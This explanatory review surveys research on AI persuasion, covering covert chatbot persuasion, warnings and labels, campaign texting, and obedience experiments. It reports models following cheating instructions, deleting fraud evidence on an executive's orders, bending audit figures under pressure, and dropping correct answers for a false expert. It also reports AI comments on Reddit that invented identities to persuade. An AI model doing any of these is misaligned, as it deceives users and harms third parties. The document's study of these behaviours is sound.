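Persuasive language is also common in chatbots' everyday answers. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between models and users, based on questions posted on Reddit. Some of the models had an instruction to persuade, and others had only minimal instructions. All but three of the 7,657 replies they analyzed contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The models mostly appealed to logic (68.9% of replies,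 versus 22.6% of human comments), while people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

This is evidence about style more than slant. The list of techniques included encouragement and logical argument, so almost any careful, friendly answer counts as persuasive, even one that argues for both sides, and a longer answer has more chances to count. The users were simulated, so the audit doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. But it does suggest that a model would not need to change its manner much to push an opinion, because its ordinary answers already use the techniques that work in the experiments.

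Whether a chatbot's unintended slant leaves people worse informed depends on what they would have read otherwise. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced from articles in 15 left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets. The summaries were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. A model with a slight lean may therefore still give readers of a partisan outlet a more balanced account than the outlet does. The audit covered only summaries, and a model has less freedom to choose the facts when it summarizes a given text than when it answers an open question.

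### Labels, warnings and lessons

Lawmakers have mostly responded to AI persuasion by requiring labels. The European Union's AI Act requires them on AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have done the same, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Several early experiments suggested that labels would weaken AI messages. In some, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. These findings are based on ratings of the arguments rather than measured changes in attitude.

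Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. People who saw an AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so a label might have removed about a sixth of the effect at most. Nearly everyone believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that factual, logical messages are credible whoever writes them.

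The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. With both in place, persuasion fell by 5.7 percentage points, about a sixth of the gap between the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one. This drop could be due to chance, but the published standard errors are also compatible with a true drop of around 12 points. The test was also not fully randomized, because the people who saw labels took part about three weeks after those who didn't.

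Telling people that a chatbot is biased against their party does more to reduce its persuasiveness. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view about economics that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each discussed it with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

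Without a message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86:

Reduction in persuasion = (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%

The interval runs from 16% to 40%. The milder version reduced persuasion by 23%. People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Tomaino found the reverse in people who believed their partner was an AI.

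The largest reported reduction in opinion change comes from a four-sentence warning that any chatbot could display. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that LLMs make mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which usually argued against their existing opinion. The warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (37% to 59%). Naming the side the chatbot would take did not clearly make the general warning more effective. The warnings had no detectable effect on people's overall trust in AI.

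"About half" is less certain than that interval suggests. The 48% is an average of percentages from 32 comparisons. In points, the warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1, only a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in people who saw no warning. But some of those 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the second time. If so, both figures understate the share of the real effect that the warnings removed.

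An AI label tells people that an AI wrote the argument but gives them no reason to doubt it. The warnings that worked told people what motive to look out for, in conversations about opinions they already held and could defend. Someone choosing a novel has no position to defend and has asked for a recommendation, which may be why warning shoppers helped so little. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has compared all these defenses on the same people and topics.

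Longer lessons may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a model in training. The exercise lowered their odds of being persuaded by AI. It also raised their scores on an AI literacy scale, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. The researchers therefore could not say why the exercise worked.

A warning about a chatbot can make people less likely to accept its corrections when it is right. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, 34% of people who saw no warning abandoned their mistaken view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one. A politician could use the same effect to protect supporters' false beliefs by calling a chatbot biased. Telling a model to use only accurate claims avoids this problem, since it weakened the model's case for conspiracy theories and left its case against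 them about as strong. But an operator who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out.

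## Evidence from ordinary use and real campaigns

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside experiments, a persuader has to reach people before it can change their minds:

Average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Most experiments are designed so that the persuasive chatbot reaches nearly 100% of participants. In ordinary use, the share of people reached may be very small. Americans mostly use Claude for work and school tasks, such as promotional writing and homework, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems of data that Anthropic released.

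### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much an AI company could shift users' political views by quietly changing the instructions of a chatbot they already use. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

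In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the chatbot without the instruction, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

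The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies might also want to promote it, since a nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Under the hidden instruction, the model was to explain UBI and add one or two sentences for or against it when a conversation already touched on a subject such as taxes or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. This was far subtler than Grok's behavior in 2025, when it brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

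In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI, chatted with a bot inside the survey, and answered the questions again. The bot openly argued against the third group's views and talked with everyone else about autumn. The table shows the effects, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SDs | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
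| Movement on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation's effect is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, close to the AI's 12.9 points in the contests with debaters. The covert effect is about 1 point, similar to that of a campaign advertisement. The researchers had predicted its direction and tested only for movement that way, which made the result statistically significant. It would be borderline in a test for movement in either direction. None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect, although they used only one of the three questions.

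### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested conversation topics about the economy and personal finance on the home page. All three groups received both features, so the comparison between them remained fair.

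By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60% of the covert group. Without the new features, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, partly because it was restrained. A classifier found about 18 conversations per person that offered an opening to mention UBI, and the chatbot used 11% of them.

A mention was not always an argument for the assigned side. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often began with the policy's benefits. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people it reached was:

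Effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD

The researchers, working with unrounded figures, report 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

If the average effect were small only because just 51% of the covert group heard an argument, those who heard one should have moved by about 0.36 SD, as people did after the overt conversation. The average for the whole covert group would then have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times what the researchers measured. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and weaker persuasion of the people reached explains the remaining factor of five.

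One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. In covert conversations where UBI came up, a median of 54 words were about it, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A passing remark leaves little room for the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive, and it doesn't answer the listener's objections.

People who heard more of these remarks did not seem to be persuaded more. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. The effects were so small, however, that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

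Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. About a quarter of respondents had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random subset, so recency may not be the only reason for the larger effect.

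Nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted, because the researchers canceled a survey planned for four weeks later after seeing how small the covert effect was. In the contests with debaters, 15% of the AI's effect remained after several months. The same decline would reduce the overt effect from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD, which is about the size of the covert effect on the people reached. With the slower decline that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for GPT-4o after one month, about 0.14 SD would remain. The lasting advantage of an overt conversation is therefore probably much less than tenfold.

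An earlier test on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, half of the participants had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half had one instructed to be balanced. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their chatbot. The slanted chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and undetectable by nine weeks. The slanted instruction was more forceful than the one about UBI and told the model not to bring up any harms unprompted. Covert persuasion apparently works better when the conversation is about the issue, as it was when Fisher and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a hidden political lean.

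### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or continue using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points. All four differences are barely statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions asked. Both groups trusted the service about equally.

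Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could lose some users if it secretly tried to persuade them. The covert group did not use the service noticeably less, but participants had a reason to stay because they were paid weekly. It is uncertain whether they would have left an ordinary product.

More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. People rated the overt chat about 1.5 SD higher on trying to persuade than the conversation about autumn, while they rated the covert chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the unmodified one. The researchers also reran 437 opening messages from the covert group with the overt instruction, then scored both sets of replies using a reward model trained on human preferences. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs. A company that wants its chatbot to be more persuasive may therefore have to make it less appealing.

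### How far the result applies

The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on UBI should be easy to change, and the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and added features that steered them toward the economy. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a more familiar and partisan issue.

Other features of the study could have made the estimated effect too small. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and they had used the service for only four weeks beforehand. Most stayed with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and never tried the more advanced Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test of overt conversations about UBI, Claude moved opinion by 0.82 SD and DeepSeek by 0.56 SD.

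The researchers also changed only the system prompt. A developer could use post-training as well, which made models up to 51% more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The same proportional gain would raise the covert effect from 0.034 SD to only 0.051 SD. But post-training could also teach a model to recognize more opportunities to persuade or choose slanted sources, and no one has measured how much that would add.

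A company could also make its chatbot favor one side on many issues at once, for years rather than weeks. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing, but they covered only eight weeks. Outsiders would have more chances to detect a bias that spanned many issues, by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

### How often people raise politics

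A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

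The share of chatbot conversations that are political depends heavily on how "political" is defined. Free Systems put politics at about half a percent of US Claude conversations in April and May 2026, because each conversation was counted only under its main topic. That made politics about as common as home furnishing. Of the political conversations, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation and nearly half ended in an explanation. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

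Elections increase these shares. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held theirs later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share by about 20%. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was about ten times as high as in September. In the weeks before the 2024 US election, election-related activity made up just over 1% of all use of Anthropic's products, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

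A small share of conversations can involve a large share of voters. Suppose that a typical user has 200 conversations in the months before an election. If 0.51% of them are about elections, users average about one each. That average could come from a few enthusiasts with dozens of political conversations each, or from most users asking once about their ballot. Published shares of conversations don't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters for an election because the enthusiasts probably already have firm opinions.

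Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Some also wanted tactical advice in prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Because she had told Claude her goal, its advice partly reflected her own views.

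These figures mostly describe Claude, and people may use other chatbots differently. A Pew survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used LLMs to text voters and hold conversations with them before the midterms. A campaign gives the model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used an LLM this way, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

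The best-documented case comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts worked with the software company Convos on a chatbot that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about her record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said that it texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and that over 10,000 replied.

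Those numbers come from the group that ran the campaign, and they measure replies rather than persuasion. Taylor won easily, but nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped, because there was no randomly chosen group of untexted voters for comparison. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that the product is "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who gets a text can write back with questions at any time. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the chatbot's answers come from material the campaign chose.

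The reported reply rate was about 0.9%, whereas all the listeners in the contests with debaters had agreed to have a conversation. People who answer a campaign's text are probably more interested in politics than those who ignore it, so they may respond differently to the same arguments. Some people in the political texting industry told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that political texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them, while others expect AI to revolutionize campaigning.

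### The cost of persuading a voter

AI makes each additional conversation very cheap, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues, whose earlier experiments compared Claude with campaign videos, included this expense when they estimated the cost of persuading one voter. According to Simon, they estimated $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods. Using an LLM therefore saves between a quarter and a half of the total cost, much less than it saves on the conversation itself.

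The Wisconsin figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that each text costs 3 cents and that one in 20 people who reply changes their vote. (Both numbers are invented.)

Cost of texting = 1,100,000 × $0.03 = $33,000

Voters persuaded = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Cost per persuaded voter = $33,000 ÷ 500 = $66

Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the reply rate would halve this cost. But a low cost per voter does not guarantee a large effect. The campaign in this example has contacted 1.1 million people and gained 500 votes, and to gain many more it would need to find more people willing to talk.

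Newer models have since become more persuasive than campaign videos, which should lower the cost per voter if people are equally willing to talk to them. But the estimates come from experiments with willing participants, while most traditional campaigning has to work on people who are barely paying attention.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies also use AI to influence people without revealing their involvement. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five such operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write and translate comments and articles. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account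 should like, share or reply to a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

Both reports measure attention rather than changes of opinion. Both also come from companies describing misuse of their own products, and cover only the operations those companies caught. In its September 2026 sample of 250,000 US conversations, Anthropic found that about five (0.002%) violated its election rules. Someone running a serious operation could use an open model, which would leave no record with any AI company.

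People can also use AI to deceive others without any conversation. During the 2024 primaries, New Hampshire residents received automated calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission responded by making AI-generated voice calls illegal, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

### The unauthorized experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how well AI could persuade people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster can award it a "delta". From late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared human. For some comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, politics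 and other traits from earlier posts so that the first model could tailor its argument.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

The experiment broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and nobody had consented to take part. In some comments the model invented a personal history, posing for example as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. In their defense, they said that asking for consent would have made the experiment unworkable, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The university issued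 a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

The reported advantage is also weak evidence. The researchers compared the AI's comments with those people normally write on the forum, rather than randomly assigning posters to receive a reply from a human or an AI. Many of the human comments are quick reactions, not serious attempts to win a delta. A delta is a public gesture rather than a measurement of opinion before and after, and some posters may award one out of politeness or for a good point that changes little. The AI's invented life stories, including one about surviving a rape, make it hard to know how much of its success came from its arguments, because a person who told the same lies might also have earned more deltas.

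The experiment at least involved people who weren't paid to listen. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so they were already willing to have the conversation, like participants in most laboratory experiments.

### Small effects in close elections

Like Linch, Simon is skeptical of AI persuaders' real-world influence, partly because changing an established view is even harder than getting people's attention. The field experiment supports this, since even people who heard the covert arguments hardly changed their views. In general elections, even human campaigns that reach voters rarely change their minds.

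The main reply is that chatbot use is growing and that an election can turn on a small effect. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. Suppose that 2 million people vote on a ballot measure, that half of them use the same chatbot, and that a hidden instruction moves 1% of those users from no to yes:

Votes changed = 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 10,000

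Each changed vote adds one to the yes side and takes one from the no side, so the margin shifts by 20,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. That shift would be enough to pass a measure that would otherwise have lost 50.4% to 49.6%.

The 1% matches the estimated effect of covert persuasion on support for a $1,500 payment, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. It also came from people who were paid to use the chatbot every week. The calculation therefore shows that a very small effect could matter, but not that a company could reliably produce one.

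Rival campaigns can both text voters and partly cancel each other out, but if a widely used chatbot were slanted, an opponent couldn't add a counterargument to its hidden instructions. Such a slant would probably have the most effect in low-profile contests, where people are more likely to ask for help deciding and often have no party label or settled opinion to rely on. The field experiment's chatbot raised its subject in passing, whereas a voter who asks about an unfamiliar judge brings up the subject themselves.

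## Experiments on whether AI follows direction more readily than people

A slanted instruction changes votes only if the speaker follows it. The closest direct comparison of how readily people and models follow instructions is about cheating rather than politics. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for a helper, then gave those instructions to both other people and LLMs.

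### Instructions to cheat

The first task was to report ten die rolls shown on a screen, for 1 cent per point reported. Nothing prevented anyone from reporting higher numbers. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

The researchers asked 390 Americans to write short instructions for someone who would report the rolls for them. The writers also stated which numbers they expected the helper to report, so the researchers could tell whether an instruction was meant to produce honest reports, some cheating or all sixes. Another 975 people each carried out four of these instructions, without knowing whether the writer had a person or a machine in mind. They could earn up to 50 cents by matching the writer's expectations. The researchers first gave the instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet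 and Llama 3.3.

In the second task, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and then someone else declared their income for them. A "tax" of 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross, so underreporting took money from the charity. This time, 869 people carried out the instructions.

People carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Many of the people who disobeyed reported the rolls honestly.

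People and models almost always obeyed when told to be honest. People were therefore harder to direct only when told to do something they might think wrong.

Human obedience also depends on the setting. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. According to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 26 of the 40 participants (65%) continued to the end. Giving someone shocks is far worse than lying about dice, but an experimenter in the same room is probably harder to refuse than a written note from a stranger.

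### Warnings and where to put them

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages to either the system prompt or the end of the user's instruction. The mildest message said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting this particular task is dishonest, and the strictest said that the model was "not permitted" to misreport under any circumstances.

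The strict message at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, the three newer models mostly kept cheating with every other combination of message and placement, while GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any message in either place. In the tax task, the milder messages also made every model except Llama mostly honest, but only when placed at the end of the user's instruction.

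A user who wants a model to cheat won't add a warning against cheating. An operator can have software add one automatically, but a warning that names the task works only for the kinds of cheating the operator has thought of.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people asked for more cheating when they could avoid spelling it out. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When people directed a simple program by writing a rule for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, a campaign that trains a chatbot solely to change opinions can end up with false claims that nobody asked for.

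### Tests of newer models

All four models in those experiments date from 2023 or 2024. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, in January 2026. Each model was told to monitor staff messages at a fictional company, protect the company's profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had discovered fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive and was now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

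The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, and 12 of the 16 did so at least half the time. Mistral Large, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 each did so in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Results ranged from 0% to 100%, so an average for "AI" is a poor guide to any particular model, and no people took the same test for comparison.

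Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, under gentler pressure. Each of nine models acted for an auditor and estimated an account balance from a file of evidence. The auditor's boss, a colleague or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. Some of these challengers asked for a lower figure, which would make the client's profits look better, and others asked for a higher, more cautious one.

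The client's request for a lower figure succeeded in only 2 of 371 trials. The six GPT-6 and Claude models also rarely lowered the figure when the boss or the colleague asked (10 of 538 trials), but they raised it in 25% of trials when the boss asked for a higher one. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, lowered the figure in 81 of 86 trials when the boss asked.

Wang then had the boss hint at a promotion for the auditor, or the client hint at a job. These hints made the models give in less often, and many models reported the matter to someone more senior. The table shows how often six of them reported it.

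| Model | Boss hints at a promotion | Client hints at a job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45% | 98% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 9% | 3% |

In older experiments that Wang reviews, human auditors gave in to instructions from superiors and pressure from clients. But those superiors told auditors to take a specific improper step, while the boss in Wang's experiment only asked the model to reconsider. The models may therefore seem firmer than people because they faced an easier test.

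A model may also favor its boss without being asked to. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. Cutting it would help the chief executive reach a profit target and earn a bonus. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1% of the budget, and those that reported to an outside auditor recommended an additional 4.3%. The difference is only weakly significant, and most of the models were small or old. The experiment had no human employees for comparison, and they would also know whose bonus was at stake.

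### Cheating and advocacy

Many people who would refuse to falsify a tax return would argue for a policy they don't care about. Competitive debaters argue whichever side they are assigned, lawyers argue for their clients, and canvassers are paid to promote causes they may not have chosen. The gap that Köbis and colleagues found could therefore be much smaller for ordinary political messages.

No published experiment appears to have given people and models the same political brief and measured how closely each followed it. The closest are the contests with debaters and canvassers, in which people and models argued for the same stances, but these rewarded people for being persuasive rather than for following instructions. The models were told to supply information, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that people reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening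 than on facts in 71% of their conversations. This shows how differently people may handle an assignment when nobody prescribes a method, but it isn't disobedience.

Models also refuse to argue for some positions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that in mid-2025, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused to argue for things like torture and human trafficking. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did in most. Refusals have been rare on ordinary policy questions, as in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. Most models, like most professional advocates, may be willing to argue either side of such questions.

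### Why a person may be harder to direct

People may resist a message because they disagree with it or find it distasteful. An employer can offer more money, but people in the cheating experiments often disobeyed even when doing so could lose them their bonus. People can also agree to a job and then do it badly, a worry that campaign staff raised with Chewning, Green and colleagues. A model's reluctance comes from its training. Hints of a reward made models less compliant in Wang's study, but a developer, or an operator using an open model, can train the reluctance away.

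Redirecting people also takes time. After eight hours of coaching, the elite debaters added only one or two factual claims per conversation, whereas a single instruction got GPT-4o to add more than 15. An operator using AI also avoids having to repeat the coaching whenever it hires someone new or changes its mind.

A single model also behaves more uniformly than a large staff, though not perfectly. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 each deleted evidence in five of ten runs with identical instructions. But over millions of conversations, an operator can measure such a rate and expect it to stay about the same until the model or its instructions change. Uniformity can also be a disadvantage for the operator. If 12 of 20 canvassers refuse to deliver a message, a campaign can send the other eight, but if its model almost always refuses, running more copies won't help and the campaign has to find another model.

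A human subordinate can also object publicly or leak the instruction. Suppose that each canvasser has a 2% chance of telling a journalist about a dishonest script, independently of the others. (The 2% is invented.) With n canvassers:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of a leak is 33% with 20 canvassers and 98% with 200, so a larger campaign has more trouble keeping its script secret if it relies on people. With a chatbot, it can reach more voters without telling more staff the instructions.

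Models sometimes raise the alarm too, as GPT-5.2 did for the injured employee and most of Wang's models did about the client's job offer. But a model can message people outside the conversation only if the operator allows it, while a canvasser can call a reporter from home. However, a system prompt is a written record, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

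### Arguing a model out of its position

An operator also loses control if users can talk its chatbot into changing sides. A voter might win over the tram campaign's chatbot or canvasser with a good argument or just by insisting. Researchers have often tested how models respond to such pressure, but they have seldom tested people for comparison.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) compares eight models with people on r/changemyview, where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The models played the part of the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

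The researchers measured how well the models matched the posters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, a model that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time:

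κ = (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest score, 0.079, and was right about 54% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that had not persuaded the poster, while GLM-4.7 more often erred by rejecting ones that had. Despite these differences, the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

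These scores don't measure whether models or people are easier to persuade, because the models were acting out someone else's reaction rather than reconsidering a position of their own. People might also be poor at guessing which reply changed a stranger's mind, but the researchers did not test this. The result is mainly a reason not to use models as substitutes for human audiences.

Other experiments test whether a model abandons a correct answer. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a note from a supposed expert who confidently endorsed a wrong answer. GPT-4 chose the expert's answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 chose it only 4% of the time.

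Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried to persuade models over three turns. They also tested whether models accept valid corrections, since never changing an answer is a fault too. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue in discussing judges that a good decision-maker must be open to persuasion but not too easily swayed. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers under misleading arguments and fixed 85% of its wrong ones under valid arguments, so it could tell valid arguments from misleading ones to some extent. The small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer at least 96% of the time in both cases.

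Training can change this. After Tan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on examples of both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones, its accuracy on safety questions under misleading pressure rose from 4% to 77%. Asking a model how confident it is seems less useful, since Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that doing so made six older or smaller models give in sooner.

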